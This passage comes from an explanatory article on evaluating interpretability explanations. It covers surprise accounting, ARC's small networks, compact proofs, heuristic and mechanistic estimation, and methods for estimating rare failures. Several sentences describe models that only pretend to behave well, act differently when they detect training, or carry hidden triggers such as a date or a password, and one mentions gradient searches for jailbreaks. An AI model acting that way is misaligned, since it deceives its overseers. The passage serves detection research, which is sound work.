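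Checking regions one at a time works only for very small networks, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If each of ten steps multiplied the number of regions by four, there would be about a million. Even at 1 bit per region, the explanation would need far more than the 13,824 bits that hold the largest network's weights, so it couldn't be a full explanation.

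For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, so that one check could replace several. It produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is for the smallest one. The analysis also led to a handmade network with 99.99% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for the trained network.

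### The 432-parameter network

In the largest of the three networks, ARC worked out approximately what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons compute. One holds the largest number so far, not counting the latest. Another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. The other three hold the gap between the latest number and the maximum of either all the numbers so far or all but one particular earlier number.

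For this task, it is useful to compute the maximum of the sequence with each number left out in turn. In the sequence 3, 9, 5, 7, the maximum stays at 9 when the 3, the 5 or the 7 is left out. Leaving out the 9 lowers it to 7, which shows both the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten of these maxima with 22 hidden neurons and has 99% accuracy.

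None of this explains why the trained network is right 95.3% of the time. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections and no clear description, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in the handmade network. The descriptions of the 5 neurons are also approximate, and their errors matter more as the neurons become more complex. ARC couldn't use what it knew to estimate the accuracy adequately, so it had no total to compare with the optimisation. It has set other researchers the easier challenge of deducing the accuracy from the weights as precisely as random sampling can with the same amount of computing. For most of the larger networks in the collection, it would consider even this a major breakthrough.

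Two readers worked on the problem in the online comments. One found that the inputs to four of the neurons closely follow a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This formula explains 99.2% of the variance in those four neurons, though about 95% on some subsets of the inputs. It doesn't cover the rest of the network or show how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

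The other reader, Martin Keane, got further. He found that disabling almost any neuron badly damages the network's accuracy, so a full explanation can leave out few of them. In his account, the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads the sequence, and its angle on the spiral indicates a position. A smaller offset, about a quarter as large, indicates whether the second-largest number came before or after the largest. He also noticed that the same neurons tend to switch on and off in the same order after a large input. For a given pair of positions, one can then treat the rest of the computation as linear, and one to three directions account for most of the variation in the output.

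Keane made the network easier to study by setting every input except the two largest to zero, which raised its accuracy to 100%. This helps to show how the network succeeds, but an explanation of its real accuracy also has to include the other eight inputs, which cause its 4.7% error rate. Keane was still working towards an estimate when he posted these results. Like the first reader's 99.2%, they show that a large part of a tiny network can be understood without producing a full explanation in ARC's sense.

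### How the rule differs from model selection

The sum of two costs resembles the minimum description length principle, and also the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a formula for choosing among statistical models. Halved and converted to bits, the BIC is

(k/2) × log₂ n + log₂(1/L)

where k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data. The first term charges for the model and the second for the surprise that remains. ARC calls its own total very similar.

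The BIC and minimum description length choose a model for a dataset, whereas surprise accounting explains a particular circuit. In the circuit example, the data would be the 256 inputs, each with the output TRUE. A coin with an adjustable bias has one parameter, which adds ½ × log₂ 256 = 4 bits. Setting the bias so that the coin always lands on TRUE leaves no surprise, so the total is 4 bits, much less than 23. The coin is an excellent model of the data, but it has no gates, so it can't show why this particular circuit never outputs FALSE. Explanations in surprise accounting may use only facts about the circuit's own gates and wires and what follows from them, so they can't replace the circuit with a simpler model.

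The two approaches are still related, because a pattern that is unlikely to occur by chance also makes the circuit easier to compress. Someone who knows the full pattern can describe the circuit in 22 bits instead of 45. The 23 bits saved therefore equal the number of bits counted for the explanation.

### What the prices depend on

The surprise of each fact depends on a reference class, the set of circuits or networks that one might have expected to find. The final OR gate adds 1 bit only because ARC's reference class contains ANDs and ORs in equal numbers. If two other kinds of gate had been just as likely, the final gate and each of the seven matches between gates would have added 2 bits. The total surprise for the same explanation of the same circuit would then be 2 + 15 + 14 = 31 bits.

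The bits of optimisation would also rise to 31, since each choice that ARC fixed would have had four options instead of two. The explanation would therefore still count as full, as long as both counts use the same class. This verdict is more robust than either number, but it becomes doubtful when someone uses one class to count the explanation's bits and guesses the bits of optimisation without any class. The analysis of the 10-parameter network comes close to this. It counts 1 bit for whether a weight between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1, which assumes that both are equally likely. If random networks of this kind nearly always had small weights, a small one would add almost no bits and a large one would add several.

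Researchers have no settled way to choose the reference class. Some explanations may need to combine several classes, and others may rest on expectations that don't correspond to any precise set of probabilities. Until someone solves this problem, a total such as 40 bits is best read as a careful informal count.

Surprise is also harder to total when a network's inputs are continuous. The circuit has 256 possible inputs, so one can add up the surprise of every output. A network that takes real numbers has infinitely many, so one can only add up the surprise over a sample, and the total grows with the sample size. Suppose an explanation gives each correct answer a probability of 99%. The total surprise is 14.5 bits for a thousand correct answers and 145 bits for ten thousand, while the number of bits needed to state the explanation stays the same. An evaluator could therefore make an explanation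 that takes many bits look worthwhile just by testing more inputs.

One can also treat the average accuracy as a single observation, but the surprise then depends on rounding. Suppose an explanation predicts that the 432-parameter network has an accuracy of 95%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the true figure is 95.3%. Under a normal distribution, the surprise is about 4.7 bits if accuracies are rounded to the nearest 0.1 points and 8.0 bits if they are rounded to the nearest 0.01. An explanation that gives only "95%", with no margin of error, has no definite surprise.

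Researchers also disagree about what the cost of an explanation should measure. There are at least three candidates:

- **Description length:** the bits needed to state the explanation.
- **Information gain:** how far the explanation moves one's probabilities from their default values.
- **Computing cost:** the work needed to turn the explanation into a prediction.

For the final OR gate, the first two both give 1 bit if everyone already knows which gate it is. Otherwise the description must also specify one of 15 gates, which takes another 3.9 bits. The two differ more when an explanation includes a correlation between two activations. A description needs one yes-or-no entry for each pair, however strong the correlation is. If the activations are Gaussian, the information gained on each input is only 0.007 bits for a correlation of 0.1 but 2.8 bits for a correlation of 0.99.

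Neither candidate detects an explanation that hides its content in the method of prediction. Suppose the method has a single switch that makes it run the circuit on all 256 inputs instead of guessing that TRUE and FALSE are equally likely. Turning the switch on takes 1 bit and leaves no surprise, so the total of 1 bit beats every explanation in the table without explaining anything. Counting computation would reveal the problem, but computation is measured in operations rather than bits, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. ARC now concentrates on a different test, which compares the error of an estimate with the computation it uses, and treats surprise accounting mainly as the definition of full understanding.

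### When a lookup table is good enough

Under surprise accounting, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. Suppose a network has learned the answers to 1,000 questions, each with eight possible answers. Listing the correct answers takes 3 bits per question, or 3,000 bits. If the answers have no pattern, training had to put all 3,000 bits into the weights. The table is then a full explanation, because its length equals the amount of optimisation in training.

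Suppose that 900 of the answers depend only on the first letter of the question. Stating the rule takes at most 26 × 3 = 78 bits. Identifying the 100 exceptions takes about 464 bits, and giving their answers takes another 281. The total is about 823 bits, so the table is no longer good enough. But the person who wrote the table may not know about the rule, so without an estimate of the optimisation, a table is only provisionally acceptable even if nobody has found an explanation with a lower total.

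The size of the weights can sometimes rule out a table without such an estimate. For the 432-parameter network, a table of the right answers to 10,000 sequences would take 10,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 33,000 bits, more than twice what the weights can hold. The network can't have memorised that many unrelated answers, so its accuracy must have a shorter explanation, though nobody has found it.

Language models are harder to explain fully, because some of what they have learned consists of facts about their training text. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack", and studying the network's weights won't show why people write that. An explanation has to take such facts as given. But if it could take any fact as given, someone could add "this model behaves well when asked to" and claim to have explained the model's good behaviour, even if the model were only pretending.

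In ARC's overview, an explanation may include measured facts about the data, such as how often people ask for homework help, but it may not assume that a network or any part of it will keep behaving as it did in a sample. This is because training has optimised the weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised the outside world in this way. The two kinds of fact also differ in complexity. A few parameters are enough to store the link between "Barack" and "Obama", while the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. A method that favours simple facts should therefore try to derive good behaviour from simpler facts. This is still only a plan, and ARC has spent very little time on how to handle real data.

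## Judging an explanation by the proof or estimate it yields

Another way to judge an explanation is to use it to derive something about the network, such as its accuracy, then check how close the result is to the truth and how much computation it took. This avoids a problem with surprise accounting, where the number of bits depends on which networks one might have expected to find.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

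Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP block, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

The explanation is that the head attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so in the sequence 12, 50, 30, 20 almost all the attention goes to 50. The positions of the numbers should hardly matter, and neither should a direct path from the last number to the output that bypasses the head. Ablation supports the claim about position. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on attention, the average accuracy was 99.93%.

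To turn the explanation into a proof, researchers write a program that computes a number from a network's weights, then prove that, for any network with this design, the number can't exceed that network's true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, and the bound's tightness is the bound divided by the true accuracy. A short proof or a tight bound is easy to get alone. Proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation, and running the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of how the network works.

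A much shorter proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. Up to a positive factor, the right answer's lead over any wrong answer is a sum with one term for each number in the sequence. If position has no effect, the sum for 12, 50, 30, 20 is halfway between the sums for 12, 50, 12, 20 and 30, 50, 30, 20. If the right answer leads in both simpler sequences, it also leads in the original, so the program only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers, which leaves fewer than 90,000 combinations. To allow for position, the program assumes the least favourable order. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

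Their sub-cubic proofs never consider three numbers at once. The program finds the worst case for each part of the network separately and adds them up, even if those cases can't occur together. Suppose the right answer's lead is f + g, and both depend on the same number in the sequence. Either f is 0 and g is within 1 of 10, or f is 10 and g is within 1 of 0. The lead is never below 9, but the minimums of f and g are 0 and −1, so adding them guarantees only a lead of −1. Someone who knows that g depends almost entirely on the shared number can move g's average for each value of that number into the first part. The first part is then always 10 and the rest is at worst −1, so the guaranteed lead rises to 9.

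This averaging trick doubled the accuracy that Gross and colleagues could guarantee with about the same amount of computation. The table gives averages over the 151 networks. The last column is the number of free values needed to describe a network's behaviour, given the proof's assumptions about its structure.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence checked | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
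| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic with simplified attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the exhaustive check and loses less than five percentage points. Shorter proofs also tended to leave fewer unexplained values. This is partly true by construction, because the assumptions that shorten a proof also reduce the number of free values.

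There is better evidence that tightness reflects the quality of an explanation. The last proof in the table treats attention scores as depending only on the size of the number attended to. This simplification fits some of the 151 networks more closely than others. Among proofs of the same type, which are about the same length, the bound tended to be tighter where the fit was better. In the simplest version, differences in fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

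Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, apparently because they don't know how the head's matrices combine to copy a number. They also say the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks.

### Why worst cases loosen the bound

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a pessimal ablation, because it has to hold even if the unexplained part of the network takes the values that do the most damage. An explanation can therefore look almost perfect under ordinary ablation but yield a proof that guarantees an accuracy of only 70%.

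Small residuals can add up to a very large error bound. Suppose a network takes the dot product of two error vectors with 1,000 coordinates each, and every coordinate is either +0.1 or −0.1. Each of the 1,000 products is +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are unrelated, the products mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.3. But unless someone can show that the signs are unrelated, the proof has to allow for a total of 10. If the right answer had a lead of 1, it would nearly always stay ahead despite the real error, but the proof couldn't guarantee it.

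Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each of the matrices that determine attention separately. The error in the resulting attention scores was small, but the worst-case bound on it was orders of magnitude larger, which left no useful guarantee of accuracy. Multiplying out the matrices would have shown that the errors cancel, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that work. They suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why errors don't build up from layer to layer. Their networks have only one layer, so the problem would probably be much worse in a language model.

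Later researchers have applied the method to other explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two follow-up papers and presents compact proofs as a test for any causal explanation of a network, regardless of how it was found.

### Assuming no structure until someone finds some

ARC, which helped to fund the work on compact proofs, concluded that proofs will never be practical for large networks, because proving a lack of structure is often much harder than proving that some structure exists. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although no one has found any pattern that would make zeros more or less common. ARC therefore wants to allow the ordinary reasoning that leads people to expect a tenth. A heuristic explanation yields a best guess, based on the assumption that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out.

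Such a guess is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn it even if the reasoning contained no mistake. For example, in the circuit (a AND b) AND (b AND c) with random inputs, each bracket is true a quarter of the time. If we treat the brackets as independent, we would estimate that the output is true 1/16 of the time. Once we notice that both brackets contain b, the estimate rises to 1/8, which is correct. A proof that the output is true at least 1/16 of the time would remain valid after this discovery.

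Researchers who study circuits already reason this way. If strong weights connect an early neuron that detects curves to a later one, they conclude that the first helps the second detect curves. They can't prove this from those weights alone, because another neuron might cancel the effect, but they assume none does unless they find one that does.

A heuristic explanation has the advantage that small errors can cancel. In the example with 1,000 products, treating the signs of the errors as unrelated gives an expected total error of about 0.3, instead of the 10 that the proof allows for. ARC produced a heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest of four numbers, using roughly the same analysis as the cubic proof but approximating the errors instead of bounding them. The resulting estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds.

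The objection is that the search for structure may not have been thorough enough. If training had given all 1,000 products the same sign, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of 30, and the calculation would not show the error. ARC accepts that such estimates can be terrible. One of its examples is estimating how many whole numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. The natural guess is half, which assumes that odd and even counts are equally common and that different numbers behave as if they were independent. A nineteenth-century mathematician could not have proved either assumption, and the second is still unproven.

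ARC replies that when a heuristic estimate is wrong by more than chance would allow, there must be a structural reason, which someone could add to the explanation. This is a conjecture, and even if it is true, researchers still have to find the missing structure. It is most helpful when ordinary testing has already shown that the estimate is wrong, because researchers then know to keep looking. If the estimate concerns something too rare to appear in tests, they may have no sign that anything is missing. Comparing total surprise with bits of optimisation could tell them when to stop searching, but only if they can measure the optimisation.

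### The matching sampling principle

In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the organisation set a more concrete standard for these estimates. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and take the mean. With 1/ε² inputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. For example, if the variance is 4 and ε is 0.1, then 100 runs give a squared error of 0.04 on average, or a typical error of 0.2. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, given a suitable explanation, one can always do as well without relying on sampling:

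(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

The estimate must take no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network, and the explanation must not be much longer than the network's weights. The estimate must also be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined. The main rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

Suppose a network takes 20 on–off inputs, the default estimate of its average output is 0, and the network outputs 1 on all 100 input combinations that someone tries. Sampling would suggest an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator corrects its default only for the combinations it has checked, which gives 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. An estimate of 1 would require an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. ARC allows the estimator to choose at random which combinations to check, because the rule only limits what can be inferred from them.

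As stated so far, the principle is trivial, because the explanation could contain the answer. If the true average is 0.4913, an "explanation" consisting of that number would let the estimator copy it, with no error and almost no computation. ARC excludes this by splitting the network's input into two parts, a context c, drawn at random after the explanation is written, and the remaining input x. For each c, the estimator must estimate the average output over x, and its squared error, averaged over c, must be at most ε² times the average variance. If c consists of 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible contexts, too many for the explanation to list an answer for each. ARC requires accuracy only on average over c because some contexts could encode complicated programs, which an explanation written in advance could not describe.

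To see why the principle might be true, imagine a circuit with 100 on–off inputs that outputs 1 on 49% of input combinations, when a simple heuristic argument predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. ARC argues that this difference is too large to be chance over 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so it must have a cause. Two gates might share an input, which the explanation can include. Or only the first 10 inputs might matter, and the circuit might happen to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to identify those inputs, and the estimator can check every combination. If it has time for only 512, it assumes that the rest split evenly, which is slightly better than sampling. ARC expects a method that never does worse than sampling to do much better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

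*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an introduction by an outside reader, presents this approach as an attempt to give interpretability a clearer goal than "complete reverse-engineering". The goal is very different from human understanding, because an explanation that meets it could be as large as the network and just as hard to read, since only the estimator has to use it.

The principle is only that a good explanation exists, so someone would still have to find it. ARC therefore has a second version, in which an explaining algorithm tracks training and builds the explanation in about the time training takes. Neither version requires the estimator to check that the explanation is true. ARC thinks this is acceptable because the second version would guarantee accuracy on average over the random choices made in training. But anyone who received an explanation from an untrusted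 source would have no such guarantee. ARC says verification would take longer by a factor roughly equal to the size of the network's weights.

### Random half-spaces

ARC first tested the principle on the geometric problem of finding how often a random direction is within 90° of each of k other random directions. Each of the k directions defines a half-space, and the answer is the share of directions that lie in all k half-spaces. This share is also the probability that all k neurons in a random one-layer ReLU network are active.

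If we treat two half-spaces as independent, our estimate is ½ × ½ = ¼. But if their directions are 60° apart, the half-spaces overlap more, and the true answer is ⅓. ARC's algorithm tracks such relationships by adding one half-space at a time. After each addition, it replaces the result with the best polynomial approximation of limited complexity. This limits the size of the calculation while preserving the information most likely to affect the answer.

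ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) includes notes on this method and related ones. Ignoring logarithmic factors, these methods roughly match or beat sampling for random half-spaces and for counting the solutions to random logic puzzles. ARC has made less progress on a third problem, estimating the permanent (a quantity similar to the determinant) of a random matrix of zeros and ones.

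None of these problems requires an explanation, because the random directions serve as the context c and there is nothing else about the computation to explain. The results show that mechanistic estimates can compete with sampling, but they don't yet test whether an explanation can convey the structure of a trained network.

### Wide random MLPs

The same is true of ARC's most developed result, which concerns MLPs with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a particular network's average output over Gaussian inputs without running it on any of them. They use cumulants, which are statistics of a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how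 far a distribution is from being Gaussian. The method has four steps.

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlations.
2. Use the first layer's weights to compute the cumulants of the weighted sums that enter its neurons.
3. Approximate how the activation function changes these cumulants, ignoring most of those above a chosen order K.
4. Repeat for every layer and read off the means of the outputs.

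A tiny network shows where the error comes from. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussian inputs and the output is ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)). The difference inside the outer ReLU has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.68. If it were Gaussian, the average output would be 0.33, but the true average is 0.28. Including the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.31. In a wide network, each neuron adds up many such terms, so the sum is closer to Gaussian and the ignored cumulants matter less.

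Wu and colleagues prove that, in a network with n neurons per layer, their basic algorithm is as fast as sampling and a second version is faster by a factor of n. To reach a squared error of about ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and the faster algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². The theorems cover networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions as the width grows, and the faster result also requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n². The theorems hold on average over random weights, so unlike a compact proof, they guarantee nothing about any single network.

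ReLU is not a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer and found similar behaviour. They compared errors at equal numbers of arithmetic operations.

| Hidden layers | Best versions compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse once K reaches 4 |

Depth is therefore a serious weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is their width. Going from two layers to eight could multiply the error by 4⁴ = 256 when K is 4. The conjecture implies that wider networks would restore the advantage. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling even when they use fewer operations, because they have not been seriously optimised for hardware (ARC, *Mechanistic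 estimation for wide random MLPs*, 2026).

When the same neuron appears more than once in a cumulant, the terms that a simple version of the approximation would ignore don't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues handle these terms separately and, for odd K, keep one extra total from the next order. When they removed both refinements, the error stopped falling with width and the method no longer matched sampling.

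ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invited other people to improve on these algorithms, starting with networks that have eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. In an example from AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, the computing budget is enough for about 32,000 runs of the network. Entrants may use sampling, so the contest also tests ARC's expectation that the best methods will be mechanistic.

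### Trained networks

The assumptions behind these results become less reliable once training changes the weights. Suppose ten activations are each +1 or −1 and, after training, their product is always +1. Any nine of them can still behave like independent coin flips. An estimator that tracks combinations of at most four activations would miss this relationship and estimate the average product as 0, when it is 1. A strong tenth-order relationship like this would be extremely unlikely in a random network, but training can produce one if doing so lowers the loss.

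Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this problem when they used their estimates for training. They trained a network with 8 neurons per layer to imitate a random network with 16 by reducing the estimated difference between their outputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the estimates have good guarantees only for random weights.

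ARC's first attempt at trained networks used a two-layer MLP with a very wide hidden layer, in which the first layer's weights are random and gradient descent trains only the second. Here the estimator does need an explanation. ARC approximates the network by a polynomial and includes tables of the polynomial's coefficients in the explanation. ARC believes an algorithm could learn these tables during training. To find the average output, the estimator must add up infinitely many combinations of the tables. In 2025, ARC could do this by brute force only when the hidden layer was enormously wider than the input, and was still looking for a method that works at more moderate widths. Even a complete solution would not cover deeper networks or networks with both layers trained.

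Wu and colleagues still listed trained MLPs as an open problem in May 2026, and ARC has had similar trouble with the 432-parameter network in AlgZoo. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. In the inductive step, an algorithm would update the explanation after every training step so that it always lists the higher-order relationships that have become important.

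One suggestion is that the explanation describe a structured probability distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. In the example with ten activations, the distribution would include the rule about their product and leave everything else random. An estimator designed for random networks could then work with this distribution. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated. A network might first apply a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse to its own weights, and the structure might exist only in the result. The explanation would then have to describe that result, because no feasible description of the weights themselves would reveal the structure.

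## Checking rare behaviour that average scores miss

Averages hide rare errors almost completely. Suppose an explanation predicts a network's output perfectly except on one input in ten million, where its KL divergence from the network is 10 nats. On that input, it might assign a probability of only 1 in 22,000 to the token the network is about to produce, but this failure adds only one millionth of a nat to the mean error. Even the dictionary that did best in Braun and colleagues' comparison raised GPT-2 small's loss by 0.125 nats, 125,000 times as much. Someone who looks only at the mean could not notice the failure or see any benefit from fixing it.

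Checking inputs one at a time avoids this dilution, but random testing has its own limit. If an explanation fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent tests reveal no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

p ≈ 3/n

so a clean run of n tests gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. A thousand clean tests put the rate below 0.3%. To put it below one in ten million takes 30 million clean tests, and a service that handles a billion inputs a day could still meet 100 failures daily. The bound also applies only to the distribution that the test inputs came from.

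### Quantiles, worst cases and shifted inputs

Researchers can go beyond the mean in three steps:

1. Report the high quantiles and the maximum of the error per input.
2. Search for the inputs on which the explanation fails worst.
3. Repeat both steps on inputs from other distributions.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) measured the KL divergence between each circuit's output and the full model's for the IOI, docstring and greater-than circuits. The paper paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 others that supplied replacement values for everything outside the circuit, giving a million pairs.

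| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | 99.99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 12.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 10.58 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 5.31 |

The means are already high, so these circuits are not cases where a good average hides bad results in the tail. The means may be high partly because the two IOI prompts in a pair could differ in object and place, whereas pairs in the original dataset differed only in the names.

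The worst pairs suggest where to look for parts missing from the circuit. For IOI, they often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. A plausible explanation is that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. The dataset has only eight objects, so the circuit may do as badly on untested ones. For docstring, seven of the ten worst pairs took their replacement values from the same prompt. That prompt had a parameter called "file", which the circuit predicted even though the prompt it was completing had no such parameter.

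The greater-than circuit did better, as its most likely answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases. In these cases, the original prompt had a late year, such as 94, and the replacement prompt had 01. Only five two-digit numbers are higher than 94, but nearly all are higher than 01, so the correct outputs for the two prompts are very different. This pattern follows from the design of the test and need not mean that the circuit is missing anything.

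A sample quantile only estimates the true one. The maximum of 59 independent errors is at least as high as the true 95th percentile with 95% probability, because the chance that all 59 fall below that percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. This is the 3/n rule again, since 3/59 is also about 5%. One needs 31,236 samples for the sample's 99.95th percentile to bound the true 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence. The million pairs reuse the same 2,000 prompts and are not independent, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso count them as only 1,000 samples in their formula.

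Despite the paper's title, its worst cases come from random sampling. A million random tests have a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs on one input in ten million. An optimiser could do better by starting from an ordinary prompt, using gradients to estimate which token change would most increase the explanation's error, and repeating. Attackers already use this kind of search to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. But a search that finds no failures may have missed some, and it doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate, as random tests that find no failures do.

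Other distributions matter because a rare trigger may become common. If the trigger in the first example appeared in one input in a hundred, the failure would add 0.1 nats to the mean error, nearly as much as the whole gap for GPT-2 small. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives several reasons to expect such a change. Attackers choose inputs that cause failures, and a model may keep pursuing a wrong goal in new situations. A model might also behave well only when it detects signs that it is still in training. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

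Researchers can test an explanation on chat logs, known jailbreaks or simulated future dates, and report each result separately so that good results on a large, easy dataset do not hide bad results on a small, hard one. They can only test distribution shifts they have thought of. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso expect even a small shift to produce worse errors for the three circuits, but they did not test any shifts.

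### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

When random tests reveal no failures, it may still be possible to estimate how often failures occur. Wu and Hilton, working at ARC, call this problem low-probability estimation. Given a network, a precisely defined distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no property of the output, the task is to estimate how often the property holds when it is too rare to find by random sampling. One could apply methods for this task to an explanation by choosing the property "the explanation's error exceeds 10 nats".

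Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a transformer gives a particular token the highest probability of coming next. They used models with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, with each token drawn independently. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model. With that budget, random sampling would almost never produce the target token.

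Two methods for estimating how often a rare event occurs, ITGIS and MHIS, use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution where the event is common, then correct for the change. Suppose a network fails when, and only when, the input contains a token that appears in one in a million inputs. If testers include the token in half their inputs, each failure counts as 0.000001/0.5, or two millionths. A thousand tests then produce about 500 failures, which add up to 0.001. Dividing by the number of tests gives an estimated failure rate of one in a million. ITGIS, the simpler method, uses gradients to decide which tokens to make more likely at each position separately. MHIS changes one token at a time in a random walk towards inputs that favour the event, so it can also find combinations of tokens.

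The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary activations, so they don't need to find an input that causes the event. QLD (quadratic logit decomposition) splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine the first part of any sample with the second part of any other, which turns 65,000 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. GLD (Gaussian logit difference) fits a bell curve to the gap between the leading token's logit and the target token's.

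The importance sampling methods did best, with ITGIS ahead on smaller models and MHIS ahead on larger ones. QLD came next, and GLD was barely better than a constant guess. This ranking depends on how errors were scored. The score used the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, so the penalty was 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate but only 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. An estimate of zero would have had an infinite penalty. Wu and Hilton avoided this by using the true probabilities of other tokens to fit a correction to each method's estimates.

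Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those true probabilities in real use. They repeated the tests on the same models and distributions with a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and needs no correction. They also added their own method, GA-AMLS, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. For instance, a probability of 1 in 100 million can be split into eight steps of 1 in 10. At each step, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, copies them with small changes, and records the share it kept. The product of these shares is the estimate.

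| Method | What it explores | Estimates for the rarest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ITGIS and MHIS | Inputs | Often zero |
| QLD | Recombined activations | Too high |
| GA-AMLS | Activations from a fitted distribution | Less biased, but more scattered |

With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, GA-AMLS did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, QLD did better than GA-AMLS because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that this bias might be preferable in an audit for catastrophic risks. A method that often returns zero is unsuitable for an audit. The comparison is least reliable for the rarest tokens, since an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

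Real failures are also much more complicated than a single token. Researchers can define some of them formally, for example by asking a second model whether the first one's code contains bugs, but they still have to estimate how likely those failures are. According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues (2026) study longer outputs by estimating how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers common, then reweight the answers as in importance sampling. This takes far fewer samples than running the prompt repeatedly.

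Jones and colleagues (2025) instead forecast rare behaviour from ordinary samples. They measure how likely each query in a small set is to produce the behaviour, then use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to predict the risk across many more queries. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Extending the trend gives a one-in-100 chance for the riskiest of a million. This makes sense if severe failures are extreme versions of milder ones. If a password triggers the behaviour, queries without the password would show no trend to extend.

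### What knowledge of structure adds

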